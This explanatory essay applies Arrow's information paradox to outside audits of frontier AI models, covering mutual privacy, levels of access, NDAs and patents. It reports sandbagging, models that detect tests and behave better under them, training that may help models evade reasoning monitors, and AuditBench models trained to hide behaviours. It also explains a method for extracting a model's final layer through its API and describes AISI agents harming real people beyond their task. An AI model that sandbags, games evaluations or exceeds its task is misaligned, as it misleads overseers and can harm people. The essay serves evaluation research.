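# Why evaluating an AI model requires revealing it, and how auditors can get around that

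## Why can information not be valued before it is seen, and does this hold for auditors?

The disclosure paradox, or Arrow's information paradox, is that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it, they have it and no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), an essay on why a market economy spends too little on research.

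Outside auditors of AI models face a similar problem. To judge whether a model is safe, they need to see things the company keeps secret, and the company worries about where those secrets will go afterwards. How similar the two problems are matters in practice, because buyers and sellers have found several ways to cope with theirs, and some of these may not work for auditors.

### Arrow's argument

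Arrow begins with the fact that information can be expensive to produce but costs very little to copy. An owner who sells it to one buyer creates a competitor, because that buyer can copy and sell it too. The owner could instead be the only one to use it, but other firms might be able to get much more value from it.

Buyers also face what Arrow calls a "fundamental paradox". He writes that the value of information "for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has it without paying.

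Some invented numbers show how this stops a trade. Suppose a chemist has found a process that would be worth 100 to a large manufacturer. In her own small plant it earns her 30, and she would lose that 30 if the manufacturer used the process too and undercut her. Any price between 30 and 100 would leave both of them better off. She has two ways to go about selling it:

- She explains the process first. The manufacturer copies it, gains 100 and pays nothing, and she is down 30.
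- She asks for the money first. The manufacturer cannot tell her process from all the others that people have offered it. One in ten of those was worth 100 and the rest were worthless, so it will pay at most 10. She refuses, because silence is worth 30 to her.

So she says nothing, and they miss out on a combined gain of 70. The offer of 10 follows Arrow's suggestion that a buyer who cannot inspect information may go by the average past value of that kind of information.

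Arrow notes that the paradox would vanish if the seller kept enforceable rights over the use of the information after showing it, which is the usual economic case for patents. He doubts that the law could ever fully enforce such rights. Using information in production reveals part of it, employees take it to new jobs, and it is hard to define one item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

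*Conditional Recall* (2025), a game theory paper, traces the problem to the fact that a buyer cannot "unknow" what the seller has shown. If a buyer who refused could take a pill to forget the information, the seller could show it safely. Even then, seeing the information might not tell the buyer what it is worth. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that the usefulness of information depends partly on facts it does not contain. The manufacturer could read the chemist's whole recipe and still not know whether it would work in its own plant.

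### How this differs from the market for lemons

Arrow's problem is easy to confuse with a more famous one, which George Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of their used cars and buyers do not. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car should change hands.

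No cars sell. At any price *p* up to 2, owners keep the cars that are worth more than *p* to them, so the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so no buyer will pay *p* for it. Raising the price above 2 brings no better cars to the market. If buyers and sellers knew the same amount about each car, however much or little, the cars would sell.

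The market fails in both cases, but a car buyer can hire a mechanic, who inspects the car and returns it to its owner. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) uses this example to explain what an inspection is worth. A perfect inspection lets the buyer take a good car and decline a lemon, instead of having to make the same choice for both. An honest seller loses nothing by allowing it. The chemist cannot offer such an inspection, because showing the buyer her process also hands it over.

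AI companies have both problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of a market for lemons in safety, where careful companies pay for precautions, careless ones can make similar claims at lower cost, and customers cannot tell them apart. That is a reason to want an inspector, but Arrow's problem gives the careful company a reason to hesitate before letting one in.

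### The parties to an audit

An audit of an AI model involves three parties. The developer is the company that built the model and holds its secrets. The auditor is an outside party that examines the model or the company and reports a conclusion. The relying party acts on that conclusion without seeing the evidence. It may be a customer deciding whether to use the model, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator, or the public. Brundage and colleagues focus on "frontier" developers, whose models are at most a year behind the best, and on models whose weights the developer does not publish. They want audits to rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information" because public information leaves out too much.

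Five terms come up constantly in this field.

- Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model.
- An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which outside software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs. The weights stay on the developer's computers.
- A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. A developer may have many checkpoints of what it sells under a single name.
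- A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Legal protection generally ends when the secret becomes public.
- A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which someone who receives confidential information promises not to pass it on, or to use it for anything except an agreed purpose.

### What makes the auditor's case easier

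Arrow's problem appears in its original form when someone wants to buy a model. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, note that a prospective buyer with free access to a model might copy it and use it without paying.

An auditor has no such use for the model. The developer usually pays the auditor, which raises a concern about independence but removes the one about free riding. The auditor also wants to take away much less information. For example, an auditor may ask whether a model gives a novice real help in making a weapon. A yes or no answer is a single bit, and grading the risk takes only a few bits.

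Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. They distinguish two problems that Arrow's buyer faces together. The "copy problem" is that whoever receives information controls what happens to it next. The "bundling problem" is that revealing one fact often reveals others, as when someone proves their age with a driving licence and also reveals their address. An audit that solved both problems would reveal the verdict and nothing else about the model. The model would then be more like a used car, which a buyer can test and give back.

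An auditor can examine some secrets without taking them away, but not others. Nobody can memorise the weights of a large model, so an auditor who tests them on the developer's machines leaves without them. But the main idea of a training method may fit into a few sentences. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms, including better model designs, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. An auditor who has read about such an improvement cannot forget it at will, so Arrow's paradox holds almost unchanged for this kind of secret.

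Developers seem to see it the same way. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators who work inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Arrow had the same worry in 1962 about staff moving between firms. The ideas under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator who works inside one lab from working at a second one at the same time.

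The possible losses also differ in size. The chemist risks 30, while a developer whose weights leak may lose its lead to a competitor and may also arm a criminal. Bucknall and colleagues mention that developers hold versions of their models without safeguards, which auditors need to measure what a model can do at its worst. They also mention that details of the safeguards could help people get around them. A higher fee cannot make up for such a leak, because many of the people it would hurt are not part of the contract.

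### What makes it harder

In Arrow's market, the same person inspects the information and decides what to do about it. In an audit, the auditor inspects it and the relying party decides, based on the auditor's report. Even a perfect inspection therefore helps only if the relying party has grounds to trust the auditor. Trask and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem", because a trusted third party that knows everyone's secrets must itself be watched.

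The dispute over publication in the autumn of 2026 was largely about this. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms that are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts were large.

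Amodei had also said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards was unconvinced. She told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A reader cannot check whether a redaction was justified without seeing what the developer removed, which is Arrow's paradox with the reader in the buyer's place. A rule that protects only real trade secrets cannot settle every case either. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

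The developer also decides what the auditor sees. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes an "edit problem", in which the holder of information can alter it before sharing it without the recipient knowing. A developer could, for example, submit one checkpoint for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may gain from such a swap because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one customers like best. They add that audits were voluntary at the time of writing, so a developer who disliked an auditor's terms could refuse the audit.

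Government testers have had the same weakness. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. According to Kelly, this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. A car buyer can look at another car if a seller refuses an inspection, but a regulator who wants to know about one particular model can't learn about it by testing a different one.

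Some models can tell a test from real use and may behave better while someone is testing them, a problem that doesn't arise in Arrow's argument or with an ordinary used car. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators therefore need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. If that is right, the comparison with the bomb-sniffing dog understates how close the auditor has to get to the secrets, even though the verdict may still be only one bit long.

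Like Arrow's chemist, auditors have something to hide. A set of test questions loses much of its value once the developer has seen it, because the developer can then build a model that does well on those questions and badly elsewhere. Buchsbaum and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which designed diesel engines to run cleanly under the conditions of the official emissions test. Even if the questions stay hidden, a developer who submits many models and compares their scores can gradually work out what the test contains. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose reporting only a pass or a fail, with some randomness in borderline cases. The number of models an auditor can safely judge before writing new questions then grows roughly with the square of the number of questions in the set.

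## What does each side have to reveal for an evaluation to mean anything?

Developers and auditors both have secrets, and each also needs some information from the other. Bucknall and colleagues call the clash between these needs the mutual privacy problem. They define it with four sets:

- *P* is the information that the developer wants to keep from the auditor.
- *R* is the information that the auditor needs from the developer.
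- *P′* is the information that the auditor wants to keep from the developer.
- *R′* is the information that the developer needs from the auditor.

If *P* and *R* overlap (*P* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅), the auditor needs something that the developer wants to hide, which creates a privacy problem. An overlap between *P′* and *R′* also creates one, and the problem is mutual when both pairs overlap. "Information" here includes access to a model or dataset, knowledge of what the other side is doing, and assurances, such as a guarantee that the developer's answers are accurate.

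### An example: testing for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose an auditor has written 200 questions about making a virus more dangerous. It puts them to a new model, which answers only 15 correctly. Perhaps the model knows little virology, but there are other explanations:

- The model knows the answers, and the developer has trained it to refuse or stay vague.
- The model gave the answers, and a separate filter blocked them.
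- The model recognised the test and did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The difference matters because people find ways around refusals and filters, but they cannot extract knowledge that a model lacks. A high score would also be ambiguous, since the model might have seen the questions in training.

To tell these explanations apart, the auditor wants a version of the model without safeguards, the reasoning behind its answers, and an account of its training. The developer would rather not share any of these, so *P* and *R* overlap.

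The developer wants to know that the auditor's staff are using the unguarded model only for the agreed test and storing its answers safely. The easiest way to find out is to watch what they send to the model, but that reveals the test. So *P′* and *R′* overlap as well.

The developer has good reason to ask. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AI agents in one of the institute's hacking tests took "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened controls on internet access and set up live monitoring.

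### What the developer's secrets would tell an auditor

The auditor can measure how much protection the safeguards give by comparing the version without safeguards with the version on sale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also suggests letting evaluators study the filters directly, which would make it easier to look for gaps.

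Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this raw text can help reveal sandbagging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating. The developer worries that a competitor could train its own model on the same text.

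Reasoning text is weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model in a way that teaches it to hide things, so the auditor also needs to know about training methods. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident in its results. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assertions that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Such assertions reveal very little about how a company trains its models, but the auditor has to take the company's word for them, and readers of the audit may not see them in full. Lucas Sato of METR said that the published GPT-5 report left out the specific wording of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning, but that no redaction affected the conclusions.

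METR has since found limits to this approach. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) warned that further training might simply make models better at evading monitoring systems. It said that traditional testing before release cannot rule this out, because ruling it out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Training data can explain both high and low scores. In the biology test, it would help to know whether the developer removed virology papers, how much dangerous material its filters missed, and whether the training data included the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that people have posted many TikZ animals online, which GPT-4 may have seen in training. Developers' public descriptions are too vague to settle such questions. OpenAI,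 for example, describes the data behind GPT-5.4 Thinking as public internet material, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Developers have reasons not to give more detail. Datasets are expensive to assemble and may contain personal data, and a detailed list could help copyright holders sue.

A model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its parts) is probably the least useful of these secrets for a biology test. It can suggest why the model behaves as it does, but the auditor mostly wants to know whether the model is dangerous. A good architectural idea is also valuable to rivals and hard to forget, so the auditor may be better off not asking for it.

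An auditor who can run computations on the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Safety training often leaves dangerous knowledge in place, and fine-tuning on a few examples can make it accessible again. By trying this, the auditor learns what a thief with a copy of the weights could do.

Some of what the auditor needs reveals very little about the model. For example, a developer could give each version an arbitrary identification number to show that it is selling the one the auditor tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this number would reveal nothing else about the model.

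### Levels of access

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define them as follows:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and read its outputs.
- With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
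- With white-box access, the auditor can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights and internal activity, and can fine-tune it.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor gets information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as code, data, documents and the results of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other kinds of access. METR, for example, used its checklist to add a little of it to an evaluation of a model's outputs and reasoning.

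In early 2024, all known outside audits of leading private models had been black-box, sometimes with a few documents added. Casper and colleagues, writing at the time, thought this was not enough. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. They also cannot separate the model from its filters. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. It can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if nothing in a model's internal activity reveals whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative, that is better evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than any number of even-handed answers.

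Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its AI law. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Access has improved since then. For the *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text, and a wide range of non-public information. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access to replace case-by-case bargaining. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a model whose release depends on the result.

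Newer evidence on whether white-box access helps is mixed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that black-box methods missed models built to underperform. It found that examining the models' internals was more promising but raised false alarms, and that fine-tuning brought out their full ability.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result for white-box tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each version and made ten guesses at what it was hiding. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The most successful tool was black-box. A second AI wrote many scraps of text for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format, which raised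 the success rate to 58%.

White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, meant to make models more honest by altering their internal activity, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

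This does not show that black-box access is enough. The AI auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often made poor use of the evidence a tool gave it. The best black-box tools also needed more control over the model's input than a chat window provides, so an auditor with the same access as a customer might not have been able to use them.

White-box access seems important when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research could not get meaningful results on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason, according to the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. Anthropic's staff could suppress the model's internal representations of being in a test, which an evaluator who can only send the model questions cannot do. When they did, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that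 the model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest.

### What the auditor has to hide

Auditors mainly want to hide their questions. If test questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well from memory. This can happen by accident, because developers train on much of the internet. In a test for dangerous abilities, though, the developer usually hopes for a low score, and if it had the 200 virology questions, it could train its model to fail those 200 without changing the rest of what the model knows. The questions may also be hazardous, since a good test of weapon-making knowledge has to touch on the difficult steps.

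Auditors also need to keep their scoring rules secret. Suppose an auditor judges a filter only by the share of harmful requests it catches. A developer who knows this can get a perfect score with a filter that blocks every request. Bucknall and colleagues give a similar example of a classifier that does well on the one measure its maker knows about.

An auditor's methods can be worth hiding for the same reason. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have predicted tests so precisely if it had known less about the procedure, though they accept there are good reasons to publish test procedures. An AI developer would not need software to detect an audit, because it usually knows when one is taking place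 and the model runs on its own computers.

Questions are hard to keep secret because an auditor who uses a company's interface sends every question to the company's servers, which can record it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test reasoning, dealt with this by dividing their hidden puzzles into two sets. They keep one fully private and do not send it to companies' interfaces. They call the other "semi-private". It is unpublished, but they use it to test models such as OpenAI's o3 through those interfaces and accept that some of it may leak.

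Some developers offer to keep no record of a customer's queries. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers do this for audits, or whether an auditor could verify that they had. This is one reason people have proposed using a neutral third party.

### Every answer reveals something

The developer cannot keep everything secret either, because every answer a model gives reveals something about it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that part of the weights could leak this way.

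A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the model's last layer multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table of weights, **W**, which has *l* rows and *h* columns. This produces *l* scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand internal numbers, so *l* is much larger than *h*.

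This means every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns. An attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, then counting the independent lists. If *h* were 3, the fourth list and every later one would be a combination of the first three. The same lists also reveal **W**, but with its columns mixed together by an unknown *h* × *h* table.

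Companies did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues moved four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth that always stayed there, and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the method on several of its models.

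| OpenAI model | *h* | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the values of *h*. The method recovers only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities does not fully prevent the attack, because an attacker who can still adjust the scores can work them out with about fifteen times as many queries.

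Auditors want those same probabilities so that they can measure a model's behavior with fewer queries. If an auditor asks a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times to estimate how often it picks the right answer, the estimate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The probabilities can give that rate in a single query. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could deal with the risk of extraction, and that software might one day detect extraction from the pattern of queries.

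A competitor can also learn from a model without recovering any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

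China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar accusations from the US government. It said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The two sides disagree about the facts and also about whether distillation is theft or normal practice.

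An auditor who asks 200 questions 100 times each makes 20,000 queries, about a thousandth of the number Anthropic says it found in either case. A developer that sells access to millions of people therefore reveals little more by letting an auditor ask the same kind of questions. The risk is greater when the developer provides things that customers don't get, such as raw reasoning, probabilities or a version of the model without safeguards.

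### Should developers see the test?

There is a case for auditors keeping fewer secrets, since developers know their own models best and may be able to improve the test. After METR, under an earlier name, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. An auditor who is bad at drawing out a model's full abilities will underestimate the danger, and secrecy makes the mistake harder to notice.

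Bucknall and colleagues accept that the developer often has the most relevant expertise. But they think an auditor could get most of the benefit by receiving more access and information from the developer, while keeping the test to itself. The auditor might waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, which they consider worthwhile for the sake of independence. This seems right for the questions and scoring rules, because helping with them would also give the developer an opportunity to cheat. The developer can still give general advice on how to get the best out of a model without seeing the questions.

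Others might want the public to see the tests too, so that outsiders can judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling but suggest an accreditation body could vet auditors instead. They would also allow more openness in areas less sensitive than national security.

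## How do patents and confidentiality agreements protect a secret that has been shown?

A patent makes it illegal to copy an invention that anyone can read about. A confidentiality agreement restricts what people may do with a secret after they have seen it. Either can let a seller explain something before the buyer pays, as Arrow's chemist needed to do, but both are harder to rely on in an audit.

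### Patents

In the United States, an inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person in the same field to make and use it. For some biological inventions, the inventor also deposits a sample. The patent office publishes the description. In return, the inventor can stop others from making, using or selling the invention for a limited time.

With a patent, the chemist could explain her process to the manufacturer straight away. The manufacturer could not legally use the process without paying, so the sale could go ahead.

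In *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* (Texas Law Review, 2012), law professor Michael Burstein explains why patents often give too little protection. A competitor who learns about a promising drug can look for a similar molecule that the patent does not cover. Patent lawyers also disclose as little as the law allows, so a buyer often needs unpatented know-how too. Some sellers use the patent as a "hostage" to get paid for that know-how, since they can withdraw permission to use the patented part if the buyer doesn't pay.

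According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, model weights probably cannot be patented in the US because bare numbers fall outside the categories patent law covers. They probably cannot be copyrighted either, because they are produced by a training process rather than a human author, although no US court had ruled directly on this by mid-2026. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), from a European law firm, finds that a trained model does not fully fit any traditional kind of intellectual property and recommends trade secrecy above all.

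Training methods have a better chance of being patented, and that chance has recently improved. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a US appeals court refused patents for applying generic machine learning to a new field without improving the machine learning itself. But in September 2025, a patent office panel held in *Ex parte Desjardins* that methods of training models can sometimes qualify. The office made the decision a precedent in November (Quinn Emanuel, *Post-Grant Patent Updates*, 2026). *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (Chiruvolu, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scope for patenting AI tools has also widened in the UK and the EU, and that this may be leading some companies to rely less on secrecy.

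The bigger obstacle for a developer is that patents are published. Chambers compares two decisions by the US patent office's appeal board. The board rejected an application that disclosed neither the algorithm nor how it produced its scores, but accepted one that identified the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and the training method. Applicants do not have to hand over their training data, but rivals could learn a lot from even a description of the data and the procedure.

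The developer would then have to catch anyone who copied the method. A drug company can buy a competitor's pill and analyse it, but an AI competitor would use the copied training method inside its own data centres, and the finished model may show little trace of it. A patent also has no force in countries where the developer did not obtain one, though people there can read its description of the method.

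In *Little patents and big secrets* (2004), the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao modelled the choice between patenting an invention and keeping it secret. They found that when legal rights are weak, inventors protect their largest inventions mainly through secrecy, because disclosure makes imitation easier. This seems to apply to an important method for training AI models. Publishing details of safeguards would also help attackers, who are unlikely to worry about patent infringement.

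### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Trade secret law requires an owner to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. For an AI company, according to Chambers, these typically include encryption, varying levels of staff access, monitoring for attempts to extract a model, staff training, and contracts.

The owner can still show the secret to selected people. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, warns that a company that discloses information without precautions or a confidentiality agreement generally loses protection, or never gets it. So a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is useful even if nobody breaks it, because it helps show that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. If someone breaks it, the owner may be able to claim damages or restrict use of the information.

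In *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court reasoned that without legal protection for trade secrets, companies would "hoard rather than disseminate knowledge" (quoted by the law professor Camilla Hrdy). By the same reasoning, a developer with a good confidentiality agreement should be more willing to give an auditor access to its model.

Auditors need this protection for their test questions too. Copyright may cover the wording of a question, but in June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use on the facts before them. So an auditor cannot count on copyright to stop a developer from training on its test. Before sending secret questions through an ordinary customer account, an auditor should also check that the developer has promised to keep them confidential.

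An NDA's main weakness is that it works after the damage is done. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner has to discover the misuse, gather evidence, go to court and show harm, all of which is difficult when the stolen thing is an idea.

Suppose the chemist shows her process under an NDA and asks for 60. A manufacturer that pays comes out 40 ahead. One that refuses and secretly copies the process gains 100, less any penalty if she proves the theft. If she has a one in five chance of proving it, copying is more profitable on average unless the penalty is more than 300, three times what the process is worth.

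An auditor has less reason to steal a secret than a manufacturer does, but it may also have much less money. Few auditors could cover a developer's losses if its weights leaked. A court also cannot ensure that everyone who has downloaded the weights deletes every copy.

Another gap in trade secret law is that it can protect harmful secrets. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) gives the example of a music streaming company with a secret algorithm. The algorithm may be a costly invention that matches songs to listeners' moods, or it may also steer them away from independent artists to save on royalties. The law protects it either way, because the legal tests are whether the information is secret and whether secrecy makes it valuable. Someone has to examine the algorithm to find out whether it does harm.

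Buccafusco and colleagues note that limited disclosure of a secret, for example to a judge or regulator, is compatible with trade secrecy, but that judges and regulators often lack the resources to analyze it properly. An expert auditor under an NDA could do that analysis without making the secret public, though the public would still have to take the auditor's word for the result.

### Contract terms that matter to an evaluator

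An evaluation licence lets the recipient use confidential material only to assess it. In a business deal, the recipient uses that assessment to decide whether to buy and doesn't need to share it. An auditor does need to share its conclusions, so an agreement copied from a business deal could allow a thorough audit but forbid the report. The agreement needs to give the auditor an explicit right to publish its conclusions and define what the developer may remove from the report.

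In an option agreement, a buyer pays for time to examine something and for the right to license it later at a price fixed in advance. If the chemist and the manufacturer agree on a license price of 60, the manufacturer would gain 40 from a process worth 100. It has a one in ten chance of that gain, so it would pay up to 4 for the option. A chemist with a good process would then receive up to 64 in total, as long as the manufacturer could not use the process without exercising the option. Audits don't lead to a sale, so only the payment for examination applies to them, and the developer usually pays it to the auditor.

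Trade secret law does not forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a product operates by taking it apart or testing it, so contracts often ban it. Some licences for models with downloadable weights also forbid using the model or its outputs to build a competitor, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026).

An evaluator's work can look a lot like reverse engineering, as Carlini and colleagues' work on OpenAI's models did. US copyright law has exceptions for good-faith security research and some reverse engineering, but an evaluator could still face a claim for breaching a contract that forbids such work. The evaluator is safer if the contract lists the permitted methods, including attempts to get around safeguards.

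A residuals clause lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember. An example in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *More About "Boilerplate" Non-disclosure Agreements* covers "information retained in unaided memory by persons who have had access" to the secrets, and allows its use "for any purpose". Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs Feedback Licenses* (2025) illustrates the practical reason for such clauses with the example of programmers who pick up techniques while working for a client and cannot easily separate them from what they knew before.

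Without such a clause, the legal position of people who remember a secret can be unclear. *Can't Get It out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) describes how early US courts struggled with former employees who took information in their memory. The courts asked whether remembered information was a trade secret at all, when they could have asked whether the employee had used it wrongfully.

Venable's *Residual Clauses in an NDA for M&A Transactions* (2018) says residuals clauses are increasingly common in company sales, where sellers are under great pressure to accommodate possible buyers. Such a clause would pose little risk to a developer's weights, but it could give away a training method that is easy to remember. Similarly, developers' staff who watch an audit could remember the topics of the questions even if they forget the wording.

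Auditors still have good reason to want some of this freedom. Much of their skill comes from experience with earlier models, such as knowing what sandbagging looks like, and a strict NDA with one developer might make them nervous about using that experience at the next. A narrower clause could let them reuse general testing techniques but not information about how a developer designs or trains its models.

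### Why many investors refuse to sign

Investors in new companies regularly hear secrets, but most will not sign an NDA before a first pitch. Day Pitney's *Why Won't Professional Investors Sign NDAs?* (2019) draws on its writer's almost nine years as a venture capital executive, which brought only a handful of requests for an NDA, all from inexperienced founders.

Burstein explains that a confidentiality agreement has a disclosure paradox of its own. Investors cannot know what they are promising not to use until they hear it, and they may already know it. An early-stage investor may see up to 1,000 companies a year and fund 20 or 30, and many of the ideas overlap. A founder who is not funded could accuse the investor of passing an idea to a competitor that had thought of it independently.

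Wilson Sonsini's *Should you require a signed NDA from a potential VC investor?* adds that investors often sit on the boards of companies they have funded. They may then have a duty to tell one company something they promised another to keep secret.

This reluctance mostly applies to early conversations. Carta's *Managing non-disclosure agreements in private equity and venture capital* (2026) describes a signed NDA as essential for entering a data room, where a potential investor reads a company's confidential documents. By then, the investor knows roughly what it will see and is seriously interested in the deal.

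An auditor is usually in that later position, because it has agreed to examine one particular model. But if it works for several developers, it may face the same conflicts as an investor. For example, it might find a dangerous fault in one company's model and suspect that another company's model has it too, but a strict NDA could prevent it from warning the other company. The auditor could ask for an exception for urgent safety warnings before it starts work, when neither side knows which company will need one.

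### Getting paid after revealing everything

An inventor without a patent or an NDA may still be able to sell an idea. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, find that an inventor with little money and an easily copied invention can explain the invention before negotiating and still expect to receive a sizable share of its value.

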